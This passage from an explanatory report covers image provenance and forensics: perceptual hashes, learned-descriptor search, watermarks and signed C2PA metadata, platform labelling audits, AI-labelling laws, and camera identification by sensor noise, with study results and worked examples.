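| Unrelated image | −12, 24, 35, −30, 8, −3, −21, 16 | 2.5 | 01101001 | 6 |

With a threshold of 2, the copy matches and the unrelated image does not. Compression flipped only the two bits whose coefficients were close to the median. Longer hashes separate copies from other images more reliably, since two unrelated 256-bit hashes differ in about 128 bits on average.

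*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) altered 2,000 product photographs in 35 ways and searched for the originals among 98,985 images. PDQ found almost every original after compression, resizing, or changes of colour or brightness. But it found none after a crop that kept 70% of the width and height, or after a rotation of 15 degrees. Both changes move everything in the frame, so the broad patterns of light and dark no longer line up with those of the original.

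### Learned descriptors and nearest-neighbour search

A learned descriptor is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an image. Developers train the network on altered copies of images so that the lists are similar for versions of the same image and dissimilar for different images. If the altered copies include crops, the network has to rely on details that remain recognisable when they shift within the frame or when part of the scene is missing.

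The system stores a descriptor for every known image and uses nearest-neighbour search to find the stored descriptors closest to that of a new image. Large systems group similar descriptors in advance, so they only have to search the groups most likely to contain a match.

PDQ failed on the 70% crop, but a copy-detection network called SSCD ranked the original first 98% of the time. Across all 35 changes, with thresholds set to allow one false match per 10 million comparisons, the best learned descriptor found 75.5% of the originals and PDQ found 49.5%. When Kazempourradi and colleagues pasted the image onto another photograph at half size, the best descriptor found 58% of the originals, but when they put it in a screenshot template, it found only 18%. The perceptual hashes found none in either case. A single descriptor covers the whole screenshot, including the buttons and captions, so cropping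 the screenshot to just the picture before searching should help.

Reverse image search lets anyone run a similar search over pictures from the public web. The results still need checking. He, Umair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Determining modified versions of social media images* that two images that look alike may not share an origin. For example, two photographers standing side by side can take nearly the same picture.

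### Searching up to 100 million images

*SImProv* (Black, Bui and colleagues, 2023) matches a picture without metadata against a trusted database of originals. It first compresses each image's descriptor to 128 bits and retrieves the 100 closest images. A second network then compares the query directly with each of these and picks the best match or rejects them all. The search took about 40 milliseconds and the re-ranking about 400, so comparing the query directly with every image in the database would be far too slow.

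The table shows how often the top result was the correct image in a database of two million images. The edited queries came from a Reddit forum for Photoshop contests.

| Change to the query image | pHash (a 64-bit perceptual hash) | SImProv, search only | SImProv, with re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes, such as noise, padding or resizing | 36.7% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Manipulation | 36.9% | 88.4% | 91.7% |
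| Both | 17.4% | 80.6% | 91.4% |

Re-ranking helped most when the image had gone through both kinds of change, as fakes on social media usually have. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) also found that direct comparison worked better, with an average precision of 83.5% for a network that processes two images together and 70.5% for one that processes each image separately.

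On 100 million artworks from the website Behance, SImProv's top result was right 99.9% of the time, but this test was easy because the 1,000 queries were only shrunken copies. With harder changes, the top result was wrong more often in the full database than in a sample of one million. The original was in the top 100 about as often in both, so the second network still had the right image to choose from.

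### Searching for the parts of a composite

A spliced image combines parts of at least two originals, so a search with the whole image may find only the source of the background. *LookupForensics* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this problem with 40,000 forged images and 800,000 reference images. Its system classifies an image as real or forged. If it detects a splice or a copy-move, it outlines the pasted region, then searches for the whole image and the region separately.

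With the same descriptor, this raised the share of correct top results from 83.7% to 89.9%. With the threshold set so that 90% of reported matches were right, the system found 72.3% of the originals, compared with 57.6% for whole-image search alone.

The weak point is the first step, because the system does not search if it classifies the image as real. The classifier was about 96% accurate on forgeries like those in its training data, but detectors miss far more of the manipulated images that circulate online. This design would also skip miscaptioned photographs. A platform would do better to search for the whole image every time and use the outlined region for an extra search.

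### False matches and platform use

A larger database contains more originals but also produces more false matches. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match, an image with no true match in a database of N images will produce N × p false matches on average. At one false match per 10 million comparisons, a list of 10,000 debunked images would produce one false match for every 1,000 uploads, or about a million a day on a platform that received a billion images daily.

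Cui and colleagues note that most uploads have no original to find, so a platform has to concentrate on high-confidence matches. But a stricter threshold misses more altered copies, and 64-bit hashes may be too short for a strict threshold to work. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no pHash threshold that kept false matches to one per 100 million comparisons, because even requiring identical hashes let through too many. Many of the false matches in their tests came from near-copies in a product catalogue, such as the same artwork on different phone cases, so the rate on news photographs could be quite different.

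Companies already use hash matching for some harmful material. In industry hash-sharing programmes, they exchange hashes instead of the pictures themselves. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that these programmes use PDQ, and that the licence for PhotoDNA, another perceptual hash, restricts it to child safety. These programmes do not show how widely platforms match debunked news images.

### Comparing an image with its original

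Once a system has found the original, it can align the two images, subtract one from the other, and mark the places where they differ by more than recompression would explain. It no longer has to infer an edit from faint traces.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this on 3,000 edited images, with thresholds they set on unedited copies of other images. A simple pixel difference after alignment located the altered area with an average F1 of 0.75. Replaced text was easiest to find, at 0.93. Areas filled in by an AI tool were hardest, at 0.56, because a good fill on a plain background changes few pixels. When the system also had to find the original, the average fell to 0.73 with SSCD and 0.53 with PDQ, so most of the loss with PDQ came from failed searches.

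Subtracting one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, can make padding or a slight warp look like an edit. SImProv first aligns the pictures, then compares them with a network trained to ignore such changes. Its map of the altered area had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.565, where 1 is a perfect match with the true area. MantraNet, an older network that detects edits without the original, had an IoU of 0.061. SImProv's map is coarse, with 7×7 cells, but it can direct a reviewer to the right part of the picture.

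Neither study tested edits in which an AI tool regenerated the entire image. Such edits would create small differences everywhere, and the comparison would have to separate them from the change that matters. This still looks easier than finding the edit without the original, because a missing car or a new facial expression would stand out from slight changes in texture.

### Reconstructing a version history

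Comparing two versions of an image shows where they differ but not which came first. Researchers in image phylogeny try to work out the order for whole sets of versions. *Provenance Filtering for Multimedia Phylogeny* (2017) describes an early method that links near-duplicates into a tree, choosing the links that keep the total difference between linked images as small as possible. A tree has only one root, but *Beyond Pixels* (2018) points out that several originals can contribute to one image. Later systems therefore build a graph in which an image can have more than one parent.

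*Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to decide whether two images share content and another to decide which is the edited version. The second network looks for signs of double JPEG compression, because an image that has been edited and resaved carries traces of two saves, while the original carries traces of only one. To bring out these traces, the system estimates what each image would look like without compression damage and subtracts that estimate from the image.

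The system took about three seconds to search 10 million images and draw the graph, while an earlier method took 12 minutes. But its graphs contained many errors, even when Lai and colleagues supplied the right images from Reddit. In that test, its F1 for links with the correct direction was 0.26, compared with 0.08 for the two earlier methods.

Scores were higher in full searches, partly because the database stored known relationships between its images. Without these, the F1 for directed links fell from 0.59 to 0.40 on the Reddit images and from 0.72 to 0.18 on a set from the US standards institute NIST. A platform would have to establish those relationships itself before benefiting from them.

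The compression clue is also likely to weaken on social media. If a platform recompresses both the original and the edit, each carries traces of at least two saves. An original that people have shared for years may also have been saved many more times than a recent edit.

Metadata can also be used to group versions of an image. He et al. used only metadata, such as an image's topic, time and place, and reported about 95% accuracy. The method depends on metadata that platforms often remove and anyone can rewrite.

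### When a match misleads

A newly generated image has no original to find, and matching can't show that it is fake until someone has investigated it. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) proposes a database of hashes of generated images, so that a platform could recognise a fake even if nobody has debunked it. The database could only cover generators whose operators contribute their output.

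A small edit creates the opposite problem, because the edited image still matches the original. When Kazempourradi and colleagues altered 1% of an image, SSCD matched it to the original 99% of the time. When they altered a quarter of it, SSCD did so 33% of the time. A platform that had marked the original as genuine and copied that verdict to every match would therefore approve most small edits. The altered arrest photograph from the White House could pass this way, because the only visible change was to one face.

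A verdict of "fake" can also spread wrongly from an edited image to the genuine photograph. A platform can reduce both risks by comparing the matched images before it copies a verdict. SImProv includes a classifier that separates manipulated versions from ordinary copies with an average precision of 0.98, even when the manipulated versions also have ordinary damage. For a miscaptioned photograph, the platform must compare the captions too, because the same picture may have an accurate caption in another post.

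The earliest copy a search finds may not be the first. The original may be in a private chat, on a site the search engine does not cover, or in a deleted post. An early copy therefore proves only that the image existed by a certain date, not where it came from or who made it. That is enough to expose an old photograph presented as new, even if nobody finds the first upload.

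## Can watermarks and signed metadata settle the question?

A mark added by the generator can identify a newly generated image that nobody has investigated, which matching cannot do. In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found Google's SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark had survived screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

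A mark can settle whether an AI tool was involved if the tool added one, the mark survived, and somebody has a program that can read it. It does not show whether the picture is misleading, and the lack of a mark proves very little.

### How a program reads a watermark

In a simple watermark, the generator holds a secret pattern that randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel. It brightens each +1 pixel by one level on a scale from 0 to 255 and darkens each −1 pixel by the same amount, which is too little for a viewer to notice. To check a picture, a program that knows the pattern filters out the smooth content, multiplies what is left at each pixel by the pattern's value there, and adds up the products. The products mostly cancel out in an unmarked picture, while each pixel in a marked one adds 1 on average.

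The program compares the sum with the spread that chance would produce:

z = sum of products ÷ (σ × √n)

Here n is the number of pixels and σ is the typical size of the leftover variation. On average, z is 0 for an unmarked picture and √n ÷ σ for a marked one, so a marked picture of 160×160 pixels with a σ of 20 would average 160 ÷ 20 = 8. With a threshold of 5, the program would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million and miss about one marked picture in 740. A billion unmarked pictures would produce about 290 false alarms, far fewer than with a visual detector such as B-Free.

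Cropping a marked picture removes some of the evidence of the watermark. If someone keeps half of the picture, the average z falls to 5.7, and the program detects the watermark in about three-quarters of such crops. If they keep a third, the average falls to 4.6 and the detection rate to about 35%. The program also has to work out how the crop lines up with the secret pattern, and each extra position it tries adds another chance of a false alarm.

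Commercial watermarks are more elaborate. SynthID uses neural networks to write and read its pattern, and developers can train such networks on cropped and compressed copies so that the signal survives those changes better. But a smaller or more damaged picture still holds less of the signal. Developers also usually have to measure a trained network's false-alarm rate instead of calculating it from a random pattern.

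### How a signature check works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Products often call the resulting records Content Credentials. The process has four steps:

1. A camera, editor or generator writes a record of what it did, for example that it captured the image or generated it with AI.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image and adds it to the record. Unlike a perceptual hash, this code changes completely if a single pixel changes.
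3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's holder.
4. A checking program recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the matching public key, and looks up whether it trusts the issuer of the certificate.

Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file can carry its history. Checking the signatures involves no threshold and practically no chance of a random false match. To forge a record, someone would need a stolen key or a device that signs things it shouldn't.

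The signature on an image's metadata covers only what the signer stated. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that these credentials do not establish factual accuracy. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a screen that displays an AI-generated image, and someone can still post a protest photograph with the wrong date even if its signed record is accurate.

Signed metadata is easy to lose, since platforms often strip it on upload and a screenshot is a new file without it. A watermark is more likely to survive both but can hold much less information. Some systems combine the two by using the watermark to look up the lost metadata in a database.

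### What each result proves

| Result | Watermark | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A tool that adds this mark probably made or processed at least part of the image | The key's holder signed this record, and nobody has changed the image since |
| Negative | The program found no mark that it could read | The signature check failed, because something changed after signing or the program does not trust the signer |
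| Missing | The tool never added a mark, or the mark is gone; the result looks the same as a negative one | The file never had a record, or somebody or some program removed it |

Signed metadata can provide evidence that a camera took a picture, but a missing AI watermark cannot. The image may still come from a generator that adds no watermark or adds one that the detection program cannot read. People who run an open generator on their own computers can often switch the watermark off.

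Suppose that half of the doubtful pictures sent to a fact-checker are AI-generated, that 40% of those come from tools whose mark the fact-checker can read, and that the mark survives in 80% of these. The check will find a mark in 32% of the AI-generated pictures. If it finds no mark, the chance that a picture is AI-generated falls only from 50% to about 40%, even if the check never raises a false alarm.

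A fact-checker may also need several detection programs. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found public detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. Checking is easier when companies share a watermark. SynthID began as Google's system, but a SynthID mark showed that somebody had used OpenAI's tools for a picture of the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026).

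A genuine watermark also doesn't prove that the event in a photograph never happened. Anyone who wants to discredit a real photograph could make a trivial change to it with an editing tool that adds a watermark, then point to the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

### Meta's tool and cropped images

Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, in July 2026. The company said its invisible watermark, Content Seal, would survive if users "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" a picture (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *Meta’s AI Detector Can’t Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*). Meta also previewed a public tool for finding the watermark.

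Reuters generated 40 pictures with Muse Image, and the tool recognised all of them. After reporters cropped each one to between about a third and a half of its original size, the tool failed to verify 22 of the 40, or 55% (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*). Some retellings, including Yildirim's, wrongly give 55% as the share that the tool still recognised after cropping.

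Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. That is a fair point, but crops of this size are not unusual. Keeping 70% of a picture's width and height leaves 49% of its area, and about half of the copies of viral images that Guillaro and colleagues collected were cropped in some way. The test shows a serious weakness but used only 40 pictures, so its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 69% for the share missed. It also included no real photographs, so it provides no false-positive rate.

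Even so, the tool caught 18 cropped pictures that a visual detector might have missed. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be much better than catching none. Running the check does no harm if the fact-checker understands that a negative result means little.

### Google's detector and the politicians' pictures

False positives are more troubling, because people tend to treat a watermark as proof. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

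The detector may have been wrong about all five, or light AI enhancement could explain some of the flags. A phone app or an assistant in a politician's office might have used an AI tool to sharpen a face, brighten a room or remove a bin from the background. If that tool added a watermark, "made or edited" would be literally correct, and the politician could honestly deny having used AI. The detector describes a removed bin and an invented crowd the same way, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

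The original camera files could help separate these explanations. If the detector flagged the posted version but not the original, the picture probably changed in between, and the editing history might show how. If it flagged an untouched original from a camera without generative features, that would be strong evidence of a false positive. Google's decision to update the detector suggests that something needed fixing, but an update can change the wording of results as well as how the tool analyzes images. Five disputed cases also cannot establish an error rate.

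Some errors come from the chatbot through which people use the detector. Google lets users upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether AI made it. According to the announcement that Gizmodo quoted, Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning". Its answer can therefore combine a watermark test with a general multimodal model's assessment of the picture, and that assessment is much weaker evidence.

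In July 2026, Lead Stories (2026) found that when staff checked two files in the same chat, Gemini could wrongly report a watermark in the second or miss one that was there. In one case, it missed the watermark in a video after staff had given it an unmarked image. Several staff members reproduced the pattern with different files. Lead Stories suspected that the fault lay in the link between the watermark test and the chatbot, since OpenAI offers its detector as a separate tool. Until Google fixes the fault, starting a new chat for every file is a sensible precaution.

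Gemini gave conflicting answers about the White House's arrest photograph, which left doubt about which tool had altered it, even though Google had confirmed the first detection to The Intercept. People could tell that the picture had been altered without relying on the watermark, because the unaltered version was public and Armstrong's attorney, who was at the scene, said Armstrong had not been crying.

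### How platforms decide what to label

Most viewers never run a check and depend on the platform's label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Meta began labelling a wider range of AI content in May 2024, applying labels when it detected industry-standard marks or when users disclosed AI use.

Audits show that platforms leave many AI images unlabelled. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IPTC then explained some of the results by comparing the marks each company's tools write with the marks each platform reads.

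| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Marks that it read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from OpenAI and Google, but not the IPTC tag that Meta uses |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC tag and OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled all of OpenAI's content, but did not read the IPTC tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Did not read the IPTC tag |
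| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | The IPTC tag, but apparently not C2PA records |

Much of the failure therefore comes from incompatibility. Google and OpenAI both write C2PA records but use different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only the simpler one. Instagram, whose owner sits on C2PA's steering committee, labelled the smallest share. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata, which would help, but a screenshot would still lose the label. Indicator also found that the device used for the upload affected the result.

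Another audit, by Rijsbosch and colleagues, covered Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. LeeYouk reports that the platforms labelled 61% of test uploads that carried standard marks, but only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified on selected high-risk subjects. The second figure is closer to what a viewer encounters, because people who intend to deceive can choose tools that don't add marks or remove the marks before posting.

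Platforms also label pictures that few people would call fake. In 2024 Instagram put "Made with AI" on a street photograph of Istanbul because someone had used Photoshop's generative tool to remove a speck of dust, as shown in PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). Meta later changed its label to seem less like a penalty to photographers who had used an AI feature on a real photograph, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

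The problem returned in 2026, when The Verge reported that Instagram was putting its "AI Content" label on pictures edited with everyday tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva, while leaving some AI-generated images unlabelled. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), which summarises that report, suggests that Instagram may be reacting to file metadata or traces of processing, but the cause is unclear. If Canva's tool writes an AI tag into the file, Instagram may be reading the tag correctly but still misleading viewers.

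On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that users must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook. It will limit the reach of unlabelled AI content it detects and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Images with minimal edits are exempt. A user whose post Meta has flagged can regain its reach either by declaring that AI made it or by asking for a review. A photographer whose real picture of a breaking event is wrongly flagged therefore has a reason to declare that AI made it, if that is faster than waiting for the review. If Meta relies on a visual detector to find unmarked AI images, wrong flags could be common because AI images are a small share of those it checks.

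### What the law requires

Four large jurisdictions have laws that require AI images to be marked. The table lists the main rules for images and the start dates in the legal texts.

| Law | Duty to mark | Duty of platforms | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generators must add machine-readable marks; organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it | None specific to platforms in this article | 2 August 2026 in the act as adopted in 2024 |
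| California AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | Generators with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool | Large platforms must read standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | 2 August 2026 for generators; 1 January 2027 for platforms |
| China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | Services must add visible labels in specified cases and labels in the metadata | Check the metadata and label posts accordingly | 1 September 2025 |
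| India's IT Rules, as amended in February 2026 | Services that create synthetic content must label it visibly and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier | Large platforms must ask users to declare synthetic content, verify the declarations and label it | 20 February 2026 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to add their marks. California's duty on platforms has not yet taken effect. It addresses the failure that the audits found most often, because it will bar large platforms from ignoring a standard record that arrives with a file.

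China's rules deal with uncertainty more explicitly than the others, requiring platforms to tell viewers when they are unsure. A platform that finds an AI label in the metadata must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user declares AI use, the notice must describe the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, the notice must describe it as suspected AI-generated content.

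The line between routine editing and manipulation remains difficult to draw. The EU exempts standard editing assistance and changes that do not substantially alter the input, and India exempts good-faith routine edits that do not materially change the meaning. Both exemptions should cover a photographer who removes a speck of dust, but a platform cannot apply them if it relies on a general "edited with AI" tag. The EU's disclosure rules also do not cover everyone who might post a fake, because the act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer.

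### What a wrong label costs

When a detector wrongly labels a real recording as AI-generated, people can cite the result as evidence of a hoax. In May 2026 NewsGuard reported that a detector had rated an authentic video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as 96.9% likely to be AI, and that people had used the result as "proof" that he was dead. A light edit to the video may have caused the error. The detector analyzed the video's visuals rather than reading a watermark, but people could use a wrong platform label in the same way, and that label would carry the platform's authority.

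A related problem is that once people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught in a real photograph can dismiss it as AI-generated. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. If the photograph has been wrongly flagged as AI-generated, that person can cite the flag as evidence.

Labels can also affect whether people believe the claim a picture illustrates, even though they only describe how the picture was made. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as intended. But they also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. The last effect is especially worrying on a platform that misses most AI images, because viewers may take a missing label as a sign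 that a picture is genuine.

That experiment is only indirect evidence about wrong labels, because the labelled images really were AI-generated. A wrong label on a real photograph would probably cast similar doubt on a true claim, since viewers usually cannot tell that the label is wrong. The size of this effect is unknown.

Disclosing AI use may also reduce trust in the person who posted the photograph. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. In LeeYouk's own study, 15 viewers rated the credibility of an AI-enhanced photograph at 2.33 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.27 for a picture without AI. The pictures differed in other ways, so the label cannot account for the whole gap. One viewer trusted a post about war graves less because the AI editing seemed unnecessary.

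Detectors may be especially likely to wrongly flag real news photographs from wars. Rawad Baroud, who runs the detection company ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause his company's detector to flag real images, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities.

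## What can detection say about who made or spread an image?

A watermark, a detector or a recovered original can show that somebody altered an image or generated it with AI, but none of them identifies that person. The question of who is behind a picture can mean at least five different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What the answer leaves open |
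|---|---|---|
| Which camera took the photograph? | A match with the sensor's noise pattern | Who held the camera, and who edited the picture later |
| Which generator made or altered it? | Traces in the pixels, or a watermark | Which of the generator's users did it |
| Which account posted it first? | Upload times, including those of private and deleted posts | Whether the account's owner made the picture |
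| Who operates the account? | Login, telephone and payment records, or an admission | Whether the operator was working for someone else |
| What did that person intend? | Messages, instructions, and conduct after a correction | Whether later sharers had the same aim |

The pixels carry traces only of the camera or generator, not of the person who used it. A platform can look for the first upload in private and deleted posts on its own service, which a public search would miss. Amerini and colleagues add the related problem of working out from a file's traces whether it came from a social network or messaging app. That helps reconstruct the file's route, but it doesn't identify the sender because millions of people use the same app.

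### Camera identification by sensor noise

Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a camera sensor slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The error is a fixed proportion of the incoming light, so it appears in every photograph that the sensor takes:

image = scene + scene × K + random noise

K is the grid of these errors, one per pixel. Researchers call the effect photo response non-uniformity (PRNU) and use K as the camera's fingerprint.

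Nobody can read K from a single photograph, because the scene and the random noise hide it. The examiner therefore takes a few dozen photographs known to come from the camera and runs each through a denoising filter. If D is the filtered photograph and R is what the filter removed, the estimate for each pixel is

K̂ = (R₁D₁ + R₂D₂ + … ) ÷ (D₁² + D₂² + … )

Suppose a pixel is 1% too sensitive. It should add 1 at a brightness of 100, 2 at 200 and 1.5 at 150, but random noise changes the measured values to 3, 1 and 2. The estimate is the sum of each measured value times its brightness, divided by the sum of the squared brightnesses. That gives (300 + 200 + 300) ÷ (10,000 + 40,000 + 22,500), or 1.1%. More photographs bring the estimate closer to 1%. Bright photographs count for more because the pattern is stronger in them, and a black frame contains none of it.

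To test a disputed photograph, a program filters it in the same way and compares the residue with the photograph multiplied by K̂. It slides one grid across the other and measures the correlation at every position. If the camera took the photograph, there should be a sharp peak where the grids line up. The usual score is the peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE:

PCE = (correlation at the peak)² ÷ average of (correlation elsewhere)²

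A peak eight times the typical background level scores 64. Examiners commonly accept a match above 60.

Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009), in *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, tested the method on more than a million Flickr photographs from 6,896 cameras. The error rates usually quoted for it are a false-match rate of 0.0024% and a miss rate of 2.4%, as repeated in *Rethinking Image Sensor Noise for Forensic Advantage* (2018). These rates are very good for checking one suspect's camera. But an investigator who compared a photograph with the fingerprints of a million cameras would still get about 24 false matches, and would need other evidence to identify the right camera.

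A match also identifies only the camera that took the original photograph, and a wholly generated image has no such camera. For the fake Pentagon picture with Osama bin Laden, a perfect match on the background would identify the camera that took the Department of Defense photograph in 2001, not the forger.

### False matches between modern phones

The method depends on each sensor's pattern being unique, but phone software now processes photographs so heavily that it can add its own pattern. Two phones of the same model may then appear to have the same sensor pattern.

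Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, tested more than 33,000 Flickr photographs from 45 phone models and 25 other camera models. They compared each fingerprint with photographs that other users had taken with the same model and counted how often the score exceeded 60.

| Camera and resolution | False-match rate |
|---|---|
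| iPhone 11 Pro Max, 12 megapixels | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro, 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9, 12 megapixels | 0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Fujifilm X-T30, 26 megapixels | 99.2% |

Some of these rates are rough because they come from only a few devices, but they are still thousands of times higher than 0.0024%. The pattern is also hard to predict. The same Huawei phone had no false matches at one resolution and many at another. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most of the false matches were portrait-mode photographs, in which the phone processes the background. Iuliani and colleagues found no such explanation for the Samsung phones. They considered whether some users had shared a camera, but location tags made that unlikely for the phones they examined, and the Fujifilm files had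 different serial numbers.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because the false matches often scored higher than a typical true match. These errors matter because, as Iuliani and colleagues note, law enforcement agencies around the world use the method, often in cases as serious as child sexual exploitation, and it has been used as evidence in court.

A study from October 2026 suggests that the individual pattern survives underneath the shared one. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple. They grouped phones by model and software version, and replaced the usual score with an adjusted one:

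adjusted score = score with the suspected phone − average score with the other phones in its group

Suppose a photograph scores 1,600 with the suspect's iPhone, and 1,550, 1,540 and 1,530 with three others. Every score is far above 60, so the usual test would match the photograph to all four phones. The adjusted score for the suspect's phone is 1,600 − 1,540 = 60, while the other three get negative scores.

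The table gives the share of true matches that each score found when Loison and colleagues set the threshold to allow 5% false matches.

| Phones | Usual score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra (three software versions) | 30.0% to 51.7% | 44.0% to 70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 32.5% | 77.5% |
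| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |

The improvement on iPhones is large, but Loison and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ready for casework. A false-match rate of 5% is far too high for a court, and the study could not measure much lower rates because no group had more than six phones. The adjusted score also assumes that the true camera is one of the candidates. In every wrong comparison in the test, the phone that took the photograph was in the comparison group, where it raised the average and lowered the wrong phone's score. If the photograph came from a phone the police had never seen, the wrong phone's score would not be lowered in this way, and an innocent person's phone of the same model might be more likely to match.

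### Shared copies and missing references

Platform processing makes a camera match harder still. If Facebook has shrunk a photograph from 4608×3456 pixels to 720×540, an examiner can shrink the fingerprint to match, but has about 41 times fewer pixels to compare. If the pattern and the random noise weaken equally, the PCE also falls by a factor of about 41, so a score of 1,000 would become 24, well below the threshold. JPEG compression then rounds away more of the pattern. Iuliani and colleagues left social media copies for later work, and Loison and colleagues used photographs taken without digital zoom that still had their metadata.

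The examiner also needs the camera, or photographs known to have come from it. *Web Photo Source Identification based on Neural Enhanced Camera Fingerprint* (2023) calls this requirement unrealistic in many situations. When an anonymous account posts a picture, the examiner may have no suspect's phone to test. Even without a phone, the method can compare two photographs with each other. If the anonymous account and a named account both posted high-quality originals, a match would suggest that the pictures came from the same phone.

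But a forger can also use a suspect's public photographs to frame them, by estimating their camera's fingerprint and adding it to another picture. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, developed methods for exposing such planted fingerprints. A match is therefore stronger evidence when the examiner knows where the disputed file has been.

### Choosing a generator from a list

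AI generators also leave traces in their images. Identifying the generator is easiest when the examiner already knows it is on a fixed list, because a classifier then only has to tell the listed generators apart, not distinguish their images from photographs.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) presents a small network that identifies which generator on a list made an image, using only the pixels. It cuts the image into patches of 64×64 pixels, scores every listed generator on each patch, and averages the scores. In one test, averaging raised accuracy from 86.9% with a single patch to 98.6% with all of them. The full system chose correctly for 98.9% of images from 25 generators and 95.0% of images from a more varied set of 27. The best of four earlier methods scored 62.0% and 57.3% on the same two sets.

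To find out what the network had learned, Livne and colleagues added the fine texture of a generated image to a real photograph. As they strengthened the texture, the network increasingly attributed the photograph to the generator that the texture came from. The same happened when they added the texture to a plain grey field. The trace is therefore a fine local texture that has little to do with what the picture shows. This also suggests that a forger could falsely implicate a generator by adding its texture to another image. Livne and colleagues did not test the network against deliberate evasion.

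Platforms tend to destroy fine texture. In *WILD*, Bongini, Mandelli and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on portraits from ten generators, then applied up to three random changes such as compression, resizing and blur. After three changes, EfficientNetB4, a standard image-recognition network, fell from 100% accuracy to 60%. A vision transformer, which relies more on the overall content of the picture, fell only from 96% to 89%. Livne and colleagues trained a version of their network to withstand damage, and it lost less than a percentage point on undamaged images, but they tested it on one kind of damage at a time.

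### Answering "none of these"

A classifier with a fixed list of generators always attributes an image to one of them. If the image came from a generator that isn't on the list, such as one released last week, the attribution must be wrong, even if its confidence score is high. A usable system therefore needs a way to flag images from unknown generators, usually by giving no attribution when no listed generator scores high enough.

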